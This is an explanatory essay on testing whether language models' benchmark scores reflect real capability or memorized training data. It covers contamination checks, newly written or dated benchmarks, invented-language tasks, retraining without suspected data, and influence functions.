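Anthropic could combine altered tasks with a search of its own data when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. Its *System Card* for the model (April 2026) describes a different check for each of several benchmarks.

Anthropic removed suspect problems, instead of altering them, from three versions of SWE-bench, the set of programming problems in which OpenAI had found signs of exposure. Another Claude model compared each solution with the official fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized it. It looked for distinctive comments and for copied code where other solutions were possible, and it ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program flagged copied comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorized, Anthropic removed the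 problem for all of them.

The result could depend on how suspicious a problem must be before the filter removes it, so Anthropic repeated the comparison at every threshold. Before filtering, Mythos Preview led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. At Anthropic's reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points, so most of it remained.

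This is good evidence that copying doesn't explain the improvement. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because a model that remembers the idea of a fix and writes it in its own code will pass the filter. In one case Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one and reproduced its helper functions exactly. Anthropic also found that as the filter let more flagged problems back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed level. Mythos Preview may have memorized some difficult problems that the others could not solve.

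Anthropic searched its whole pretraining corpus for items with distinctive answers from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs there. It then altered 100 items by hand, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed much to Mythos Preview's score.

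The conclusion is reasonable, though the result is less decisive than it sounds. Higher scores on the altered items mean that *R* + *D* was negative. Since familiarity should not hurt, the altered items were probably a little easier, though with only 100 items, chance may also have played a part. If they were five points easier, a three-point benefit from recall would not show in the scores. Having people answer both sets would show how much easier they were. The result does rule out a large benefit from recall, unless the altered items were much easier, and Anthropic had tried to keep the difficulty the same. Exposure to most of a benchmark had apparently helped the model little, which fits the experiments in which models forgot test items over a long training run.

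Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures. Many of the pictures were in the training data, but only a few questions used charts or figures that someone could alter without changing the difficulty, and those few would not have represented the rest. Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card, omitting a score that readers could not have interpreted.

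BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview got 86.9 percent right with the tools the task is supposed to require, and 24.0 percent when Anthropic removed search and any separate reasoning stage. Some of those correct answers came at the end of long replies in which the model worked through the possibilities from what it knew, so Anthropic also looked only at replies of up to 5,000 tokens, where 15.1 percent were correct. It considers this the better upper limit on memorized answers. A short correct reply can still come from general knowledge, which would make the true figure lower. But a test without search would miss any leaked answers the model might recall only after seeing a search result.

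## Tasks that could not have been in the training data

An altered test item still resembles the original. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reworked mathematics problem relies on the same reasoning, which a model could have learned from the original's solution. Testers can avoid this by using tasks that did not exist, or that nobody had published, when the developer collected the training data.

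Such tasks can be new in different respects, and each supports a different claim. The examples here use ciphers.

| What is new | Example | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| The item | A freshly written message at shift 3 | The model can decode shift 3 and isn't recalling old messages |
| The rule, though its parts are familiar | Each letter shifted one place further than the letter before it | The model can combine steps it learned separately |
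| The domain | A message in a language with almost no written text, with a dictionary in the prompt | The model can learn an unfamiliar subject from the prompt |

A new item tests the first premise, that the capability is real. It provides little evidence about the second, because a model that trained on a million school mathematics problems should be able to solve one more. A new rule does test the second premise, if that premise means that no training task shared the rule, but it is hard to be sure that a rule is new. A tester might well invent the cipher in the middle row without knowing that Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, described essentially the same one in the early 1500s. In a new domain, the prompt has to supply the facts, so the tester has to find out what the model learned from the prompt.

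### A new set of school problems

GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, came out in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar set, GSM1k, which people wrote without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took about the same number of steps. Another person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This check and a final review reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the researchers then removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

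They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems, they were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. GSM1k was therefore no harder, at least for people, and a model that did worse on it had probably benefited from familiarity with GSM8K.

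The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. A score of 80 percent on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance does not explain an 8-point gap, though it could explain a gap of a point or two. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap.

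Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps (*r*² = 0.36), which suggests that they had memorized some of the problems. This correlation leaves most of the variation in the gaps unexplained, and training on similar problems could account for some of it.

Even models with large gaps could do some mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a Llama model with more than 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They suspected that strong models had also been trained on GSM8K problems but could solve new ones equally well.

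### Problems with a date

Writing a new test by hand is slow, but programming competitions regularly publish new problems. LiveCodeBench collects them from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. A tester can use only the problems published after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that the benchmark also helped detect contamination and possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older coding test.

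A collection of dated problems needs constant additions. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, the sixth version of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. All of them could have been in the training data of a model whose cutoff is later than April 2025. *USA* follows the common practice of testing on problems from a recent period, which reduces the risk of overlap with the training data but removes it only if the period begins after the cutoff. The cutoff has to cover post-training, when a developer may add newer problems.

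MathArena does the same for mathematics by testing models on a competition within hours or days of its end, before a developer is likely to have trained on the problems. It flags any model released after the competition. By late 2025 it had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, usually giving each model four attempts at each problem.

They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because one exam may be harder than the other, they used human contestants' results to predict how much a model's score should change. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than predicted, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about 40 points better. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition run by university students. Both 2024 exams had been public for about a year, so the likely explanation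 is that training data included more of the AIME problems.

These competitions have few problems; the AIME has 30. Balunovic and colleagues report GPT-5's score on the 2025 AIME as 95.0 percent, plus or minus 3.9 points. The margin is calculated as if four attempts at each of the 30 problems were 120 independent answers. But a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, so the margin for how GPT-5 would do on other problems of this kind should be wider, possibly up to twice as wide.

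### Old problems in a new competition

Even a problem that is new to a competition may already be on the web. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a web research tool, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked on the question site Quora in what bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. The solution starts from

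9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56

so *b* + 7 has to divide 56. With *b* above 9, it can only be 28 or 56, which makes *b* 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. A model that had learned to solve the Quora question would only have to add the two bases. This makes the question a semantic duplicate, and a search for the wording of the AIME problem would probably have missed it.

The researchers say that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results. The score of OpenAI's o1, which came out before the competition, supports this. It solved an average of 24.5 of the 30 problems, or 81.7 percent. Even if it solved all eight problems with near copies purely by recall, it still solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75 percent. The search may have missed other near copies, but there would have to be many more for recall to explain the score.

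### From under 5 percent to 97.6

AIME problems require only a number as the answer. Balunovic and colleagues warn that a model may find the right answer by recognizing a pattern or trying many cases, without the reasoning a mathematician would want. The US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which the AIME is a qualifying round, has six problems that require full proofs and are worth seven points each.

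MathArena's researchers had experts grade models' proofs for the March 2025 USAMO soon after the competition. The first models they tested scored below 5 percent. Similar models were doing well on the AIME, so it was reasonable to suspect that the models were better at finding answers than at reasoning.

The researchers later tested six models on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which also has six proof problems. GPT-5 did best with 16 of 42 points (38 percent), three points short of a bronze medal. It had written 32 proofs for each problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. One of the human judges looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10 percent without this step.

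Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 97.6 percent on the 2026 USAMO, equivalent to 41 of 42 points. The competition took place after the model's training cutoff, so the model can't have recalled the solutions. Near copies of a few problems in the training data might have helped, but they could hardly produce an almost perfect score on six proofs.

The 2025 result was a fair judgment of the models tested, but not of language models in general. An uncontaminated test has since shown that language models can construct proofs, not just recall or guess answers. The 2026 score does not show that Mythos Preview acquired this skill without training for it. Past olympiads and their solutions are widely available online, and a developer that wants a model to write proofs has good reason to reward it for good ones.

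### Keeping the questions secret

A competition paper stops being a clean test for new models soon after it appears. A secret test can last longer because its questions stay out of web crawls, but testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's servers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k. They believed companies did not normally train on such material, but they kept back a small number of finished problems in case the rest leaked. A model that did much better on the main set than on the reserve would be suspected of having trained on the main set. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95 percent.

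If the questions are kept secret, other researchers can't check them or repeat the test. New questions can also be expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

The makers of a secret test also decide who sees it. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI, led to a dispute. Balunovic and colleagues object that selective access gives some developers an advantage that outsiders cannot assess. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Relying on an OpenAI model's FrontierMath score therefore partly means trusting how the company used its access. Testing the model on a second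 set of problems that no developer has seen would reduce the need for that trust.

### Puzzles written by a program

A program can generate a fresh test for every model. Suppose it makes puzzles about five people of different heights, with clues such as "Ana is taller than Ben", and draws the names in order from a list of 1,000. There are about 990 trillion ways to choose the names alone, so a new puzzle is almost certainly not in any training corpus.

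These puzzles all share a template, though, which can be in the training data even if none of the puzzles are. A developer may train on puzzles from the same program, or from another that works the same way. The model can then learn a procedure for ranking five people and use it on every new set of names, much as Olmo 3 improved on unseen MuSR mysteries after training on others from the same generator. Success on new puzzles from a familiar generator therefore shows that the model can handle new items, but not necessarily a new rule. Testing it on a new rule requires keeping whole templates out of training, and an outsider usually can't verify that a developer has done so.

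The ARC-AGI tests, a series that began in 2019, try to make the rules new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and then apply that rule to another grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March 2026, gives these percentages for two leading models:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
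|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | 68.8 |

The models can clearly solve puzzles of this kind, but it is unclear whether the rules were new to them. The survey suggests that much of the gain may come from huge amounts of synthetic training data. If a developer generates millions of grid puzzles, many of the test's rules will resemble one that the model has practised. The survey has no direct evidence for this because the developers have not published their training data. Systems that competed under a limit on computing power did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, with a best score of 24 percent. Outsiders can examine how open systems work, but they can't learn from those systems' lower scores how the larger models succeeded.

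ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of environments that nobody has seen before. A player has to explore each one to find out how it works and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player takes to complete each level, including those used for exploration, compared with a human baseline. Each level is scored from 0 to 115 percent, with the top scores going to players more efficient than the baseline. An environment's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and the final score is the average over all environments, up to 100 percent.

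Counting a model's actions shows whether it learned quickly or through long trial and error, which a pass-or-fail score would not show. The environments still need to be unfamiliar, because a model that had practised on similar ones could skip much of the exploration and appear to learn quickly.

A tester can apply the same idea to code by inventing a programming language and putting its manual in the prompt. If the language is just Python with different keywords, a model only has to learn a short vocabulary. To make the language's rules new, the tester would have to change how programs run, for example by having each line take effect only after the next one.

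### Disguised languages

Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school pupils, use puzzles designed to need no outside knowledge. A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and asks for translations of new sentences. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) explains that the solver can infer every necessary rule from the examples. The puzzles are hard for weaker models. Ruder, in *True Zero-shot MT*, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo got about 20 percent of the answers in one collection exactly right.

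The languages are real, however, and a model may already know something about them. The LingOly-TOO benchmark therefore respells each language consistently. This preserves the patterns that a solver needs, but the words no longer match anything in a dictionary.

*Load-Bearing Context* instead deletes selected examples from the prompt and records which questions depend on them. A model that still answers such a question correctly must have guessed or used knowledge from elsewhere. This also helps check the third premise, because it shows which answers depended on the prompt.

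### Learning Kalamang from a book

Fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea speak Kalamang, and it has almost no presence on the web. In Machine Translation from One Book, a 2023 benchmark by Tanzer and colleagues, a model has to translate new Kalamang sentences using a 500-page grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in its prompt. Garrett Tanzer supplied the human score himself. According to Ruder, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks, consulting the example sentences and the internet. None of the models in the original study matched his score.

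In early 2024 Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a million tokens at once, enough for the whole book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that it scored 59.1 when translating into Kalamang, which was better than the human score. The original study had reached 45.8. These scores use chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's technical report as saying that the model "learns to translate English to Kalamang at a similar level to a person" with the same material.

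The comparison with a person was rather weak. Each direction had only 50 test sentences, most of them short and easy. Google also asked the human translator, who was not fluent, to rate both the model's translations and his own. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) raises both objections, but it mainly examines what the model had learned from the book.

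They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and combined the test sentences into a single set of 100. They then separated the book's translated examples and words from its grammar explanations. Their measure, chrF++, also accounts for word order, so the scores are not directly comparable with Google's.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
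| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Grammatical explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Five similar examples for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The first row is the baseline without the book. Gemini may have seen the grammar and a Kalamang dictionary in training, since both were already public. But without the book, it did worse than a simple program that looks up each word in a dictionary. The program scored 18.9 into Kalamang and 18.2 into English. Gemini could therefore make very little use of anything it had seen in training without help, and nearly all of its skill came from the prompt.

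The other rows show that most of the benefit came from the examples. When Gemini translated into English, adding the explanations to the examples did not improve its score. When it translated into Kalamang, it scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. That advantage shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers presented the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence. A prompt with a few well-chosen examples did even better, though it was less than a hundredth of the book's length.

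The explanations alone raised the score by 11.6 points for translation into Kalamang and 14.8 for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute such gains to vocabulary. Scores were higher when the prompt contained a larger share of the test's words, and the explanations mention many Kalamang words. This correlation is based on a small number of prompts, so it can't rule out some benefit from the grammar itself.

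The researchers also spent about an hour training a small translation model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's example sentences. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but nearly 6 points lower than Gemini when translating into English. Ordinary training on translated sentences could therefore produce much of what had looked like learning from a grammar.

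Gemini learned to translate some Kalamang from the book, but there is little evidence that it learned by studying the grammar, as a person might. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) notes that Tanzer and colleagues, in the original benchmark study, also found the translated sentences to be critical.

Aycock and colleagues found that a short list of grammatical features, such as word-order rules, slightly improved Gemini's ability to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. A 2025 study by Marmonier and colleagues found that models could learn constructed languages to some extent from descriptions of their grammar, but struggled to generalize to complex constructions.

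Models can also get better at using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model prompts with dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, grammar passages for 11 languages and dialects, and rewarded it for good translations. Its average chrF score on five other languages, including Kalamang, rose from 18 to 27. Training it to imitate correct translations lowered that average to 9, although this method worked better for the languages it had practised. The rewarded model had apparently learned something about using prompt material that carried over to other languages.

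The five languages that the researchers call "completely unseen" were absent from the extra training, but they may have appeared in the models' earlier training. Aycock and colleagues treated one of them, Guarani, as a language that models had already been trained on. Kalamang may also stop being a reliable test. The benchmark has been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on it or on papers that quote its sentences, so a tester has to remeasure the score without the book for each new model.

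## Training again without the suspected data

New tasks can show that a model copes with unfamiliar material, but not which part of its training made that possible. Data ablation can identify that part by comparing a model trained without a chosen kind of data to one trained on everything. This is the most direct test of the second premise, because that premise is about cause and effect. A search of the corpus can show that it contained solved cipher messages, but the developer has to train a model without them to see whether it would have learned to decode ciphers anyway.

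### What to hold constant

Suppose a developer suspects that web pages about ciphers taught its model to decode them. The developer removes those pages and trains again, and accuracy falls from 60 to 35 percent. Part of that drop may come from training on less text, which usually makes a model worse at everything, so the developer should replace the removed pages with the same number of tokens of other text. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so both models should start with the same weights and train on the remaining text in the same order.

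Replacing any large block of text might also do some harm, whatever it was about. The developer can measure this by training a third model without an equal amount of randomly chosen text. The effect of the suspected data is then

effect = accuracy without the random text − accuracy without the suspected text

If the third model scores 58 percent, the cipher pages were worth 23 points rather than 25.

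If a model retrained without the suspected data still has the skill, then a model can learn it from the remaining data, but the original model may not have learned it that way. For example, web pages and a reward environment might each be enough to teach a model ciphers, in which case removing only one of them would leave the skill intact.

### Grammar without examples

Linguists have run some of the clearest ablations because they have long disagreed about how people come to know that a sentence is grammatical when they have rarely or never heard one like it. They distinguish direct evidence, which is examples of the pattern itself, from indirect evidence, from which a learner has to infer the pattern (*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, 2024).

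In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) described an experiment on the word order of English questions. It used 48 models, trained on 1 million to 1 billion words of filtered or unfiltered text, to test whether direct evidence affects what a model learns and whether indirect evidence is enough. In 2024, Patil and colleagues applied the same idea, which they called filtered corpus training, to 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the direct examples from a collection of Wikipedia text and trained a model on the rest. They then checked whether the model gave a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", a higher probability than an incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketches". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this work, reports that removing the examples generally had only a modest effect.

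How much generalization this shows depends on the filter. For "this sketch", the filter removed the pattern only when it involved nouns from the test, so the training text still contained phrases such as "those products". The model had to extend a familiar rule to new nouns. Other filters removed a whole structure. One targeted sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", where "themselves" has to match "adults" and not the nearer "Victoria". It removed sentences with that structure, whatever their nouns, so the model had to generalize further to succeed.

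*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies one rare construction. English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but can also say "a beautiful five days", with "a" in front of a plural. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 examples of this in a 100-million-word corpus, removed them, and repeated other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

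The test used about 2,000 phrases that people had rated as acceptable and that did not appear in the corpus. For example, to get "a beautiful five days" right, a model had to score it above each of "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25 percent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus got 70 percent right, and models trained without the examples got 47 percent.

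The filter might have missed some examples, although it found 17 of the 18 in a final check by hand. To test whether a few missed examples could matter, Misra and Mahowald scrambled the word order in 300 of the examples and trained models on the result. This barely changed how well the models did on the scrambled pattern, so 300 missed examples probably don't explain the 47 percent.

Further ablations showed that much of the skill came from phrases that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". When the researchers removed these phrases as well as the direct examples, the models assigned the unseen construction a 36.5 percent lower probability on average. Removing a larger amount of random text lowered it less. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look more like the construction, had almost no effect.

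The models had therefore generalized from common constructions to a rare one. But 47 percent accuracy is too low to count as a capability, if a capability means reliable success. The direct examples made up only 0.02 percent of the utterances in the corpus, but without them the models lost a third of their accuracy.

### Removing a whole subject

Removing a body of facts from the training data gave a very different result. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could stop a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The strong version of their filter dropped every document that contained two or more key terms from a list drawn from scientific text on the subject. This removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained the filtered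 models on some of the remaining text twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

The standard test of this knowledge has four options per question, and a person who always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, while their scores on unrelated general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

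A model that fails a test may still have the knowledge but need the right prompt or a little training to show it. The researchers checked for this by training the filtered models further on 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models relearned far less than models in which a different technique had suppressed the knowledge after training. The suppression wore off quickly even when the researchers trained those models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filter had therefore mostly kept the knowledge out of the models rather than hiding it.

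The filtered models still did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A tester who gave such a model a search tool might conclude that it knew the subject, although the third premise would be false.

Filtering affected what models learned about the grammatical pattern less than what they learned about the biology, partly because the remaining text offered more to infer the pattern from. A model can work out "a beautiful five days" from the way English treats other amounts, but it can't work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment from general biology. The filters also differed in breadth. Misra and Mahowald's first filter removed only the construction, while O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, including any explanations and related facts in them, and chose to remove too much rather than too little. When Misra and Mahowald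 filtered more broadly, their models got worse too.

A developer who removes only solved shift-8 messages from the training data tests whether the model needed examples of the task, while removing every page about rotation ciphers tests whether it needed the rule. A report that a model kept a skill after retraining on filtered data means little unless it describes what the filter removed.

### A model with no text after 1930

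A developer can also exclude a subject by training only on text written before it existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital computers did not exist yet, so the corpus should contain no computer programs.

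For comparison, they built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained it on text from the web. Talkie scored lower on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well at understanding language and handling numbers. Anyone who wants to run further comparisons can get the twin from talkie-lm on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

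The twin models differ in more than the date of their text. Software transcribed talkie's corpus from scanned pages and made many errors. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from such transcriptions as from human ones, and 70 percent as efficiently after simple cleaning. The old text also covers a different mix of subjects. If talkie is worse at something, transcription errors may be part of the reason, so comparing the twins is a less controlled test than removing known passages from one corpus.

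Levine and colleagues then tested whether models trained on old text could learn to program from examples. They gave HumanEval, the Python test, to pairs of old-text and modern models trained with various amounts of computation. The prompts included a few random Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and counted as solving it if any attempt was correct. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

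One task the model solved involved a rotation cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but the prompt supplied nearly the whole program, and 100 attempts make a lucky edit much more likely. The result is better evidence that the model learned a little from the prompt than that it can program.

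Some later text got into the corpus despite a filter for anachronisms. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, later text can get in because the 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, library catalogues contain wrong dates, and editors add footnotes to old texts.

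Talkie probably didn't learn Python from these leaks, since a model trained on a lot of Python should be able to write more than one-line programs. But the leaks would seriously weaken a claim that the model had predicted the United Nations.

A tester looking for leaks should check whether the model gets modern details right, because a model may answer fluently about things it has never encountered. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model of Classical Chinese gave a grammatically flawless but completely wrong explanation of Bitcoin in terms of ancient rituals involving jade.

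Modern models also influenced the version of talkie that people can chat with. Its post-training began with questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its replies during further training, and Claude Opus 4.6 held conversations with it that became training examples. After similar training, the 7-billion-parameter version had started to answer in the style of list-based web articles. In a post also called *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) noted that the chat model is not "entirely pure" for this reason. Tests of what a model can learn from old text should therefore use the base model, which had no post-training.

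Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. *Chronologic* (2026), a September test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. There are several smaller projects of the same kind. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes a home-made model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900, which cost about $80. He also lists others, including GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) covers the same kind of training.

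The supply of old text may limit how far this approach can go. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (How to build a historical language model resistant to anachronisms), argues that too little of it is ready to use for training very large models. Levine and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect to collect well over a trillion tokens, enough in their view for a model like the original ChatGPT, but DeepSeek used more than 30 trillion for its V4 models. If a historical model can't learn to program from examples, it may be too small, and a much larger model trained without code might still learn to.

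### Estimating an ablation without retraining

Each ablation needs at least one new training run, which is too expensive to repeat for every suspicious document in a large corpus. Influence functions, a method from statistics that researchers have adapted to language models, estimate the result of an ablation from an existing model.

Let *f* measure the model's error on a test question, for example its loss on the correct answer. If the corpus has *N* documents, removing document *i* changes *f* by approximately

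Δ*f* ≈ (1/*N*) **q**ᵀ**H**⁻¹**g**ᵢ

Here **g**ᵢ lists, for each of the model's parameters, the rate at which the loss on document *i* changes as that parameter increases. The list **q** contains the same rates for the test question. The Hessian, **H**, describes how the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters, and its inverse is used to estimate how far the parameters would move if the document were removed. If Δ*f* is large and positive, the error would grow without the document, so the document helps the model answer the question.

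For a model with 7 billion parameters, **H** would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) approximated it for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they took 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answer to each question.

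The answer to a factual question was in one of the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent of the time with the larger one. For the calculations, the researchers found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But the documents did contain such answers. A search of part of the sample found steps of the solution for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500.

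The documents that most influenced calculations tended to explain a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This was mostly not true of control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation.

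These results suggest that the models generalized, learning a procedure from some examples and applying it to new numbers. They also contradict any claim that the models were never trained to calculate slopes, at least if that means no training document showed the rule. The pretraining data spelled out the rule, sometimes as a working program.

The evidence has gaps. Ranking a full corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. The documents that matter most for calculation could be rare and missing from that sample. The researchers consider this unlikely because the answers in the sample had little influence and the influential documents were plainly relevant. Their analysis also left out attention, the one of each layer's two main components that lets the model combine information from different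 parts of a text. It ignored the fine-tuning data as well, although the answers came from fine-tuned models.

The formula is exact only if training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but the loss of a neural network has a far more complicated shape. In practice, the result is closer to the effect of giving a document slightly more or less weight in a model that is already trained. The method can also underrate redundant documents. If a thousand pages explain the same cipher, removing any one of them changes very little, so each may get a low score even if the model needed at least some of them.

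Dai and colleagues tested the method against real ablations. They used models with 67 million parameters and the 15 grammatical patterns from Patil and colleagues' experiment. For each pattern, they set aside the direct examples and found the 60,000 other sentences with the most influence, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. They then trained new models without those sentences, using the same starting values and sentence order as before. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency.

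Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for every pattern and in all five versions of the model. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing the influential sentences also did more harm than removing 60,000 direct examples, perhaps because many direct examples remained. Influence scores can therefore identify a group of sentences that matters, but they are less useful for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose. Some of the largest losses were on patterns that the models had barely learned in the first place.

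### Applying the result to other models

Dai and colleagues needed 270 training runs and about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics chips, even with very small models. Nobody could do the same with a leading model, so most ablations are evidence about small models, and it is unclear how well their results carry over to large ones. According to Dai and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues found in 2025 that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, but Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that the text that most influences larger models shares less wording with the question. When Briakou and colleagues removed translations from PaLM's training data, the smaller model lost a much larger share of its score than the larger one. A developer can train models of several sizes to see whether the effect shrinks with size, but would still have to extrapolate to the largest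 models.

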